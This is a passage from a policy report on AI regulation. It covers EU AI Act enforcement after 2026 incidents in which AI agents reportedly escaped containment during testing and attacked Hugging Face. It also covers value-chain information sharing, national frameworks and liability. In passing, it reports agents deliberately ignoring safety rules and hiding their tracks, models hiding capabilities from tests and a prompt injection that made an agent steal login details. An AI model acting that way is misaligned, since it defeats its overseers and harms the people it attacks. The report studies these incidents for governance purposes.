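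An independent panel of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly examined the Hugging Face breach. In the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's immediate lesson is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its graver concern is that the way developers now train agents can give them aims nobody intended, which they may pursue by deliberately ignoring safety rules and covering their tracks. Better containment would help with careless security, but it may not be enough against an agent that understands the safeguards and plans around them. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control. (Yoshua Bengio, its co-chair, also led one of the groups that wrote the EU's Code.)

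The Code covers both explanations. Signatories must assess the risk of loss of control and isolate models so that they can't copy their own weights out. That security measure doesn't quite fit an agent that attacks another company without copying out its own weights, so the assessment of loss of control matters more here.

### What the Commission has done since August

The duties under Article 55 began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order a company to take specific measures and fine it up to 3% of its annual turnover. Before these powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

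On 24 August, the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, explained in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that they went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Office asked how these developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a first request can receive another, and risks a fine if it doesn't answer that one.

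The Office then turned to the summer's incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily provided documents, but the Office found them insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office wanted to know about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. Independent experts on the Act's Scientific Panel contributed questions. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

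On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission hasn't found that either company broke the law.

### Does the Act cover a model under test?

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service. The incidents happened during testing, so the companies may have a complete defence. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act "very clearly" doesn't cover development and testing. He says it is "a bit of a stretch" to argue that an agent was put into service because it escaped, and that the law wasn't written with such escapes in mind. His comments to Euronews appear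 in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

Practical reasons support Scannell's reading, as does the text. Researchers need to study dangerous behaviour before release, and a developer that could be fined for every failed experiment might run fewer experiments. It would also be odd if a laboratory outside Europe came under the Act because of a model it never intended to sell there.

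An anonymous Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing as such (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). In the official's view, the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case, where those affected included customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Virkkunen maintains that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

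The virus comparison is a good argument for having a law on escapes, but it does less to show that the Act already covers them. The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to effects on the EU market, whereas a developer's duties depend on placing a model on that market. Under the Commission's approach, whether the Act applies also depends on whom the agent happens to attack. If the same carelessness let an agent attack a company with no European customers, the Act wouldn't apply.

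The exemption has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. That exception probably doesn't apply to these attacks, because the Act uses the term for planned tests of an AI system outside the laboratory, and nobody planned the attacks.

The Code also supports the Commission, because its signatories accept that they should manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. A voluntary code can't extend the Act, but companies that signed it will find it awkward to argue that containment during tests was not their responsibility. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

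The Commission may be able to act even if the laboratory experiment is exempt. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell other models with systemic risk in the EU, and the Code requires a developer to update its report on such a model if an incident or near miss involving a similar model seriously undermines the case for accepting the reported model's risks. The Commission could therefore ask whether an agent's escape in the laboratory revealed a danger in the models on sale, and whether the company reassessed them. Its question about changes to the companies' risk assessments fits this approach, which would work only if the tested model was similar enough to one on the market.

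### How far can the AI Office rely on a developer's own assessment?

Most of the evidence about a model comes from the company that made it. When the Act's Scientific Panel met Virkkunen in October, its experts warned that leading developers were investing in increasingly powerful models without adequate security and safety practices, according to the Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny. This raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported, which would make it hard for the AI Office to question developers about them.

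The public sees even less than the Office does. Under the Code, the Office receives unredacted reports unless national security law requires redactions. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The developer may leave out details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. If the omitted details included examples of failed monitoring, people who read only the summary could trust the model too much.

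A developer can also report everything honestly and still be wrong. If a model recognises its tests and hides what it can do, its scores will make it look safer than it is. The danger grows if new models are harder to monitor, because the developer is then less likely to notice the deception. A regulator that checks only whether a developer followed its own framework would miss any risk that the framework's tests can't detect.

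In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to close this gap. In their open letter, summarised by Uuk, they point out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results itself. The Commission has the legal power to evaluate models, but it would need enough specialists and computing power to repeat the important tests and look for dangers the developer hadn't thought of.

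## What information must pass between the actors, and does it?

The AI Office can demand documents from a developer and fine it for refusing. A company that builds on the developer's model has no such power, although its own safety checks depend on much of the same information.

Making a developer responsible for its model and an employer responsible for how it uses the model works only if somebody learns the relevant facts from both. Suppose the developer finds that its new model tends to drop details from the middle of long documents, and the employer knows that its applicants send ten-page CVs with their main qualifications on page five. With only one of these facts, neither has reason to expect that a hiring tool built on the model will reject good engineers.

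### What an integrator learns about the model

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that intend to build on them, unless the open-source exemption applies. The documentation must give those companies a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The minimum contents, set out in Annex XII, help companies connect the model to a product but include little about how often the model fails.

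| What the integrator needs to know | What Annex XII requires | Can the integrator test it? |
|---|---|---|
| How to connect the model | Formats, maximum input size, necessary tools, licence | Yes |
| What the developer permits | Intended tasks and acceptable-use policy | No need |
| What the model learned from | Type and origin of the data, and how the developer selected it | Hardly, without the data |
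| How often it errs in a particular job | No error rates | Yes, with enough realistic examples |
| Which tests the developer ran, and which went badly | Nothing | No |
| Whether a rare phrase triggers bad behaviour | Nothing specific | Only by luck |

Developers of models with systemic risk must document their evaluation results for the AI Office, but not for their customers. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that a developer could report good performance on a broad range of tasks and add a few general caveats, and its customers would have little means of demanding more.

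Developers that signed the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice must normally answer a necessary request for further information within 14 days, and the Act lets downstream companies complain to the AI Office. But an integrator can ask a precise question only if it already suspects the fault. For example, the maker of the hiring tool would have to think of asking how the model handles the middle of long documents.

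### Extra help for high-risk products

The Act requires more cooperation when the product is high-risk. Article 25(2), as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies when a company takes over as a system's provider by giving the system a high-risk purpose. The original provider must then give that company enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and "failure modes", and allow targeted access for testing. The duty to disclose limitations would clearly cover a warning about long documents.

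A provider can avoid this duty by ruling out high-risk uses, and it may have to rule them out anyway to avoid falling under the strict rules itself. *Regulating AI Agents* describes draft Commission guidelines of May 2026 under which a general-purpose assistant counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the other materials showed that high-risk uses were feasible and foreseeable. An employer that put the assistant to a high-risk use despite a valid exclusion would have to document the product without the provider's cooperation.

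Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or other component for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The article doesn't list specific items, so the parties have to work out what compliance requires.

The exemption from written agreements for suppliers of free and open-source tools does not cover suppliers of general-purpose models. A developer that publishes a model under an open licence can therefore be exempt from the documentation duty in Article 53 and still need a written agreement with a company that builds a hiring tool on the model, though it may never learn that the company exists. A licence might contain some of the necessary terms, but it can hardly commit the developer to helping with a particular product.

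These duties will apply to uses such as hiring from December 2027. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. The fines cover "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator doesn't include a company that only supplies data or tools. An integrator might therefore be fined for lacking an agreement that its supplier refused to sign.

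### Three products with a gap in the contracts

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, June 2026) applies Article 25(4) to three simplified value chains. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members are regulators, companies and universities.

In the simplest case, a company builds a high-risk product, such as a recruiting tool, on another firm's general-purpose assistant. The assistant runs on a third firm's model, as Microsoft's Copilot runs on OpenAI's. The company building the product has a contract with the assistant's supplier but none with the model's developer. Read literally, Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act seems to require a contract with the developer too. The assistant's supplier can't simply provide the information instead, because it may not have full information about the model either.

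Another company uses a model through a cloud service, fine-tunes it there and connects it to a collection of documents. Its contract is with the cloud company, and it may have none with the model's developer or the supplier of the fine-tuning data. A description of the fine-tuning data stays accurate unless the company trains the model again, but a description of the documents may be out of date the next day. The cloud company may also hold the logs that would show what went wrong, and the Act requires the product's provider to keep only the logs under its own control.

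The hardest case is a group of agents, each running on its own model, that sorts job applications and calls outside services. One agent might query a search engine to check an applicant's former employer. The connection exists only while the system is running, so the search company may not know that its results affect a hiring decision, and the product's provider may not know in advance which services the agents will use. The provider can't sign a written agreement with a supplier it doesn't know about. The open-source exemption doesn't help, because a web service can be free to use without having an open-source licence.

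Schnurr recommends passing information along existing contracts. The recruiting company would ask the assistant's supplier, which would get the answer from the model's developer. Only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk product would have duties under Article 25(4). A supplier could exclude high-risk uses in its terms, unless its marketing or other conduct showed that it had accepted such uses. It would have to answer only requests necessary for a specific legal duty, and a customer could ask more about a component that strongly affects the product's risks.

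The method of sharing would depend on how sensitive the information is. A supplier could publish a component's purpose and main functions, and disclose performance figures and test procedures to customers under a confidentiality agreement. It could show details of security weaknesses or data sourcing only to a regulator or a trusted third party that checks them, though Schnurr acknowledges that the Act currently provides no separate legal basis for telling a regulator instead of the customer. Suppliers would announce updates and new risks without being asked, since customers can't ask about a change they haven't heard of. Customers would request information when they had questions about their own product. The AI Office could put all of this into model contract terms.

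Passing information along existing contracts is much more practical than making every integrator find and negotiate with every company upstream. But a warning can get lost at each link. If each company passes on 90% of the relevant warnings, 81% get through two links and 59% get through five. A company in the middle may not see why a warning matters, or may prefer not to reveal a weakness in its own product. Schnurr concedes that Article 25(4) mostly does not cover the links further upstream. In the recruiting example, the developer would owe the recruiting company nothing under that article, and the assistant's supplier would have to rely on the general documentation and whatever its own contract provided.

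The proposal mostly removes the search engine's duty. That is fair to the search company, but it leaves the product's provider to bear the risk alone. The provider could restrict its agents to approved services and record what each service returned, but this would make the agents less useful.

The paper belongs to the same company-supported series as Schnurr's work on changing AI systems. Microsoft, one of the supporters, sells cloud hosting and an assistant, so it would benefit from a narrow reading of suppliers' duties. The practical case for using existing contracts doesn't depend on who paid for the paper, but the case for letting suppliers opt out deserves more suspicion.

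### What agents change

Even a developer that discloses everything it knows can't describe risks that arise only after someone connects its model to particular tools in a particular workplace. *Regulating AI Agents* illustrates this with an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office vending machine. The first attempt lost money, and Claude did much better in Anthropic's offices once it had better models and oversight tools. But the same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An accurate report on the trial in Anthropic's offices would have given the newspaper little idea of how the system would perform there.

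Outside services can also change what an agent tries to do. *Regulating AI Agents* describes another case, in which attackers hid instructions in a website and used them to make Google's Antigravity agent steal a user's login details and code. Documentation of the underlying model could warn about this kind of attack, but not about that particular website.

Risk management for agents therefore has to continue during use. Much of the new information comes from the deployer, who chooses the agent's tools and permissions and may have the most control over it in use. Yet *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the Act's only performance-related duties for deployers of high-risk systems are logging and monitoring.

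### Reporting incidents back up the chain

Providers of high-risk systems must collect information, partly from deployers, about how their products perform after sale. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans. The Act also requires some companies to report serious incidents, which include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; major disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of fundamental-rights law.

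| Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a model with systemic risk (Article 55 and the Code) | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay under the Act. Under the Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Provider of a high-risk system (Article 73) | National authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents |
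| Deployer of a high-risk system (Article 26) | The provider first, then the authority | Immediately |
| Developer of a model without systemic risk | Nobody | None |

After the initial report, a developer following the Code sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reporting deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident. If a hospital tells the integrator about a death and the integrator tells nobody upstream, the developer's ten-day reporting deadline never starts. The Code therefore expects developers to make it easy for users and downstream companies to report incidents to them.

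Article 73 of the EU AI Act, on incident reporting, has applied since August 2026, but it probably binds almost nobody until the delayed rules that define high-risk systems take effect. Developers of models with systemic risk already have to report incidents, although this duty may have gaps. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

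*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, an earlier CERRE paper by Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), identifies a wider gap. The developer of a model without systemic risk has no duty to monitor the model after release or report serious incidents. The Act also doesn't require the developer and downstream companies to tell each other about these incidents. A written agreement under Article 25(4) may fill part of the gap, but the Act requires one only for high-risk products.

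The chatbot that answers questions about medicines could fall into this gap if it isn't a medical device. Suppose it recommends a dangerous dose and a customer dies. The small firm that sells it would have to inform the authorities if it believed the chatbot posed a risk, because the EU's general market surveillance rules cover ordinary AI systems too. But the firm wouldn't have to tell the model's developer. The developer wouldn't have to warn the firm either, even if ten other companies had already reported similar incidents to it.

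Meyers and colleagues accept that legislators may have left this gap to limit the burden on companies. They would require every actor to share the information others need to meet their obligations and resolve incidents. They also want the industry to build a common incident database, like those in aviation and cybersecurity, with standard forms and protection for trade secrets. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that gave support or input to this paper, but its finding that some developers have too few duties is hardly in either company's interest.

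A shared database would help most with faults that look like isolated mistakes to each company that sees them. But it would need a rule on who must contribute. A developer that reports its own failures helps its rivals learn from them and risks losing customers, so a voluntary database would probably miss many of the worst cases.

### How much do developers disclose?

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures what developers make public. Companies get one point for each item they disclose from a list of 100, which covers how they build their main model, what it can do, and how they distribute it and track its use. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025, when the index covered 13 companies. That year IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

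Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added questions on how companies acquire data and monitor their models, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Still, the companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. An integrator would need information about use and effects to learn from other customers' failures.

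The index doesn't count what a developer tells a customer in confidence or reports to the AI Office, so a low score doesn't prove that integrators are badly informed. Large customers can negotiate for more, but a six-person company will often have to rely on what the developer publishes.

Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. A detailed description of the training data could help a rival copy the model. A list of methods that defeat its safeguards would be dangerous if it leaked from any one of thousands of customers. The Act requires documentation but also protects trade secrets. Schnurr notes that companies may also regard performance figures as commercially sensitive.

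These reasons are strongest for model weights, unpublished training methods and unfixed security flaws, and much weaker for known failures in ordinary use. IBM's score suggests that a company can publish far more than its competitors do, although a developer at the frontier may have more valuable secrets to lose. A notice that a new version omits more details from long documents would reveal little to a rival and be of almost no use to an attacker, but the maker of the hiring tool could use it to decide what to test before switching.

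## How do the United States, China and other countries divide responsibility?

The EU's AI Act places duties on model developers, integrators and deployers, although many of the rules for integrators and deployers don't apply yet. Other governments have mostly concentrated on one part of the value chain. California and New York regulate the largest developers, and China regulates companies that offer AI services to the public, while Singapore offers advice to everyone in the chain. These frameworks also differ in how far they cover unreliability, misuse and societal systemic risk, and in whether they are binding.

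### California and New York

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it applies to "frontier developers", who train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. This threshold is ten times the one the EU uses to presume systemic risk. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

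New York's RAISE Act copies these thresholds and most of the duties. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The table uses the amended text from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| Duty | Who has it | California | New York |
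|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it | Large developers | Yes | Yes, in more detail |
| Publish a report with each new model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | Yes | Yes |
| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
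| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | Large developers | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
| File ownership and contact details, and help pay for the regulator | Large developers | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | Large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million therefore has to report incidents, but neither law sets a civil penalty for failing to do so. For a company just above that threshold, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity may give a large developer more reason to comply than the fine does.

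Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
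- evades the control of its developer or user.

This covers little beyond the extreme end of misuse and unreliability. It excludes an invented court ruling, a biased hiring tool and the Grok images. It also excludes a cyberattack in which criminals direct the model at every step, however much damage it does, unless the model also evades someone's control. If an unsupervised agent stole $2,000 from each of a million people, the loss would be $2 billion, but the thefts might not count as a single incident. Societal systemic risk is not covered, and neither law counts a fall in share prices as property damage.

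The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury, or if the harm reaches the catastrophic level. The only other reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was reported hurt, so SB 53 would probably have required a report only if the models had deceived OpenAI in this way.

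Neither law gives integrators any duties. An integrator can read the developer's public report, which lists the model's intended uses, restrictions and supported languages, but the developer doesn't have to tell it how often the model fails. Most modifiers have no duties either. Fine-tuning counts towards the computing total, but a company becomes a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's law also expressly lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, but gives no rule for deciding who that is.

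Wang and colleagues argue that rules for general-purpose models tend to be broad but shallow, because the only features that all uses share are technical ones such as computing effort, which are poor proxies for most harms. That criticism applies less to these two laws than it would to a law that used computing effort to prevent discrimination. The risks that a model will help someone with weapons or that people will lose control of it depend heavily on what the model can do, so computing effort is at least a rough guide to them. But a state that wants to protect job applicants needs a separate law aimed at how AI is used. Colorado passed one for developers of high-risk systems in 2024, though its legislators later postponed it.

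### Washington and the states

Congress has not passed a law setting general safety duties for model developers, and the White House has tried to limit state regulation. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies have to win in court or wait for Congress to act.

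The order didn't stop states from regulating AI. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that state regulation was increasing. On 6 July, Illinois adopted a law requiring large AI companies to have risk frameworks and annual independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). California and New York ask large developers to explain how they use outside evaluators, but don't require an audit.

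Congress can override state laws ("preemption"), but its members disagree about how far to go. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year pause on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a narrower draft, the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but states could still regulate how companies distribute, offer and use AI products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws.

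In exchange, federal law would adopt most of the duties in the state laws. Large developers would have to hire a licensed independent auditor within a year of the law's passage and every six months afterwards. The auditor would see unredacted documents and judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate. The draft drops the words "single incident" from the definition of catastrophic risk, so the million thefts might count. It also removes the requirement that an incident cause actual harm, but omits models that deceive their developers.

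The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the federal draft's penalties may be weaker than California's, because they appear to be capped at $1 million a day for a continuing violation. But they could be much tougher on a single long violation. A developer that published its framework 90 days late could owe up to $90 million under the draft, but only $1 million in California if a court treated the delay as one violation. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

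The draft would in effect make Washington responsible for developers and leave integrators and deployers to the states, but these responsibilities overlap. A state might require the vendor of a hiring tool to test it for bias before sale and correct any it finds. If the vendor can correct the bias only by fine-tuning the model again, a court would have to decide whether the state was regulating the product's use or the model's development. The split also carries a risk that Laufer and colleagues identified in their mathematical model. If Washington's standard for developers is weak and the states tighten theirs for integrators, developers may leave more of the safety work to their customers.

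By September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of other AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

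The Democrats then won majorities in both chambers in November, and AI became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. In a letter of 19 November, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) complained that the Senate was acting too slowly and asked the candidates for a plan. Giella (2026) reports that the challenger, Chris Van Hollen, wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers for the risks they create. A bill would still need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

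US federal oversight of frontier models before release is mostly voluntary. A June 2026 executive order created a scheme that lets developers share models with the government for security assessment. But the government can also impose restrictions without an AI statute. That same month, an order restricting foreign access led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone.

### China's advice and China's rules

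China has an advisory framework that covers nearly every AI risk, and binding rules that focus on companies offering services to the public. A standards body, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, published the advisory framework, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, with other institutions in September 2025. The framework groups risks by where they arise, so its classes are quite close to those of Maham and Küspert.

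| Class in the Chinese framework | Examples | Closest class on the 2023 map |
|---|---|---|
| Risks inherent in the technology | Unreliable output, biased algorithms, poisoned training data, insecure systems | Unreliability |
| Risks from applying the technology | Cyberattacks, crime, access to knowledge about weapons, manipulation of opinion | Mostly misuse |
| Risks derived from its application | Changes in employment, demand for energy, emotional dependence on AI, loss of control | Mostly societal systemic risk |

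The framework pairs these risks with technical measures, such as cleaning training data and testing models against attack, and public measures, such as laws, standards and education. It gives separate advice on developing models, building and deploying applications, running them and using them. It also warns that defects in a foundation model can pass to the models that others build on it. Authorities and companies can grade a risk by the setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use.

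The framework is broader than the EU's definition of systemic risk and far broader than SB 53. It covers both loss of jobs and loss of control, and it gives some advice to each part of the value chain. But it is not a law, and a developer can't be fined for ignoring it.

China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They do not cover organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Providers must use lawful training data, protect personal information and take responsibility for the content their services generate. If they discover illegal content, they must stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities. They must also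 act against users who break the law, for example by suspending their accounts.

In China, services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and a filing with the authorities before launch. In practice, officials have used a simpler registration for applications that call a model that has already been filed. This reflects the different roles of integrators and developers, but integrators are still responsible for their own services. Separate rules in force since September 2025 require labels on AI-generated content and make the platforms that distribute it responsible for some of that work.

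China's service rules cover unreliability and misuse much more fully than California's rules do, because the authorities can act before a catastrophe happens. They also serve political control. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", so a chatbot can break the rules by accurately describing a forbidden subject. Holding one visible company responsible makes the rules easy to enforce, but a small provider may have to answer for faults in a model it can't retrain.

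### South Korea and Singapore

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes duties on more of the value chain than the American laws do. It distinguishes companies that develop and supply AI from companies that use that AI to offer a product or service, roughly what this report calls integrators. An employer that only uses a hiring tool generally counts as a user and has few duties, and the job applicant falls into a separate category of affected persons.

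Companies offering generative AI must tell users about it in advance and label the output. Those offering "high-impact" AI, in areas such as healthcare, hiring, lending and energy, must manage risks, protect users, provide for human oversight and explain results as far as technically possible. An integrator that doesn't substantially change the AI's functions can rely on measures the developer has taken. This saves small companies from repeating the developer's work, but nobody may check for faults that appear only in the integrator's setting.

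The Act also requires operators of the most advanced systems, for which the computing threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to monitor safety incidents. It therefore covers ordinary unreliability and some misuse, but responds to societal change mostly through public support and planning.

The Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a representative if it passes any of several thresholds, including one million daily users in the country. Administrative fines are small, at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing them.

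Singapore has chosen voluntary guidance. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, from May 2024, proposes dividing responsibility according to how much control each party has. It follows the example of cloud computing, where the host secures the infrastructure and the customer secures what it runs there. Under the framework, developers should disclose facts about data, testing and safeguards in a standard form, much as food companies label ingredients. For open-weight models, the framework advises integrators to download from reputable sites to avoid tampered copies. It also suggests insurance and other ways of compensating people harmed when this division of responsibility fails.

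A second framework, published in January 2026, covers AI agents. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions before use, decide which actions need human approval, test and monitor the agent, and train the people who work with it. It also recommends that they settle responsibilities with outside suppliers by contract, but the guidance is voluntary, so a small company can't use it to make a large developer accept a contract term.

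### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom relies mainly on existing regulators, an approach Teichmann describes as "pro-innovation" and "context-driven". A government white paper of March 2023 gave them five principles to apply within their own fields, including safety, fairness and accountability. The principles aren't binding, but the laws the regulators enforce are. For example, the data protection regulator can act on a chatbot that leaks personal data, and the medicines regulator can act on a diagnostic tool that counts as a medical device. This approach gives responsibility to regulators who know the setting in which the harm occurs, but it leaves gaps between their remits, such as the one that kept Ofcom from investigating the standalone Grok service. The AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but it depends on developers' cooperation and can't block a release.

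### A foreign model in a local product

The table compares the frameworks outside the EU.

| Framework | Main actors | Unreliability | Misuse | Societal systemic risk | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP | Catastrophic only | Catastrophic only | No | Yes; New York from January 2027 |
| Chinese framework 2.0 | Developers, integrators, deployers, users | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
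| Chinese service rules | Providers of public services | Yes | Yes | Partly, through control of content | Yes |
| South Korea's Act | Developers and integrators | Yes | Partly | Little | Yes, with mild fines |
| Singapore's frameworks | Developers, integrators, deployers, users | Yes | Yes | Little | No |
| UK approach | Whoever existing law covers | Depends on the sector | Depends on the sector | Little | Principles no, existing laws yes |

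Suppose a Canadian company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes its weights. A small local firm uses them to build a medicines chatbot for pharmacies, and the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. The Canadian company has no local office and has never heard of the firm.

| Place | Canadian developer | Local firm |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Has duties for the model, including for systemic risk, unless it clearly excluded EU use | Few duties under the AI Act, unless the chatbot is a high-risk medical device |
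| California or New York | None under the frontier laws, because the model is below 10²⁶ FLOP | None under the frontier laws |
| China | Probably none, because it offers no service to the public there | Answers for the chatbot as the service provider |
| South Korea | Possibly some, if publishing the weights counts as supplying AI to the Korean market | Must disclose the use of AI, and manage risks if the chatbot is high-impact |
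| Singapore | Advice only | Advice only |
| UK | Probably no regulator | Answers to the medicines regulator if the chatbot is a medical device |

(In every row, ordinary consumer, health and compensation law may apply as well.)

If the Canadian company had used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train its model and earned more than $500 million, New York's law would apply from January to a copy running in the state, even if only the local firm ran it. The Canadian company would have to publish a framework and summaries of its risk assessments. But the law still wouldn't require anyone to prevent one dangerous dose, because that is far from a catastrophic risk. In China, the extra computation would change nothing for the local firm, which would be responsible for the dose in either case.

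Holding the local firm responsible is practical because a regulator can inspect it, fine it or stop its sales. Chinese authorities can have a non-compliant foreign service blocked, but that doesn't affect a copy of the model that the firm has already downloaded. The drawback is that if the bad dose came from the original model, every other local firm that built on it would have to find the same fault by itself.

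## Who pays when a general-purpose model causes harm?

If the medicines chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose and a pharmacy's customer takes it, a regulator may be able to fine a company that broke a safety rule. The fine goes to the state, not to the injured customer. Compensation comes from liability law, which lets a court order whoever is legally responsible for a harm to pay the victim. Unlike regulatory duties, which apply before anyone is hurt, liability begins with an injury, and a company may have to pay even if it followed every rule.

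### Fault, defect and causation

Victims usually sue for either fault or product liability. A fault claim, such as negligence, requires proof that the defendant took less care than a reasonable company would have. In a product liability claim, the manufacturer pays if its product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, even if the manufacturer was careful. In both cases, the fault or defect must have caused the injury.

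A long value chain makes all of this hard to prove. The evidence of fault is in the files of companies the customer has never heard of, and each may have acted reasonably given what it knew. To find a defect, a court has to decide how many errors people should expect from a language model, since every model makes some. Causation is hard to show because the wrong dose could have come from the original training data, the pharmacists' answers used for fine-tuning or the chatbot's standing instructions. The customer may also be unable to reproduce the answer, because the developer has since replaced the model.

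### The revised Product Liability Directive

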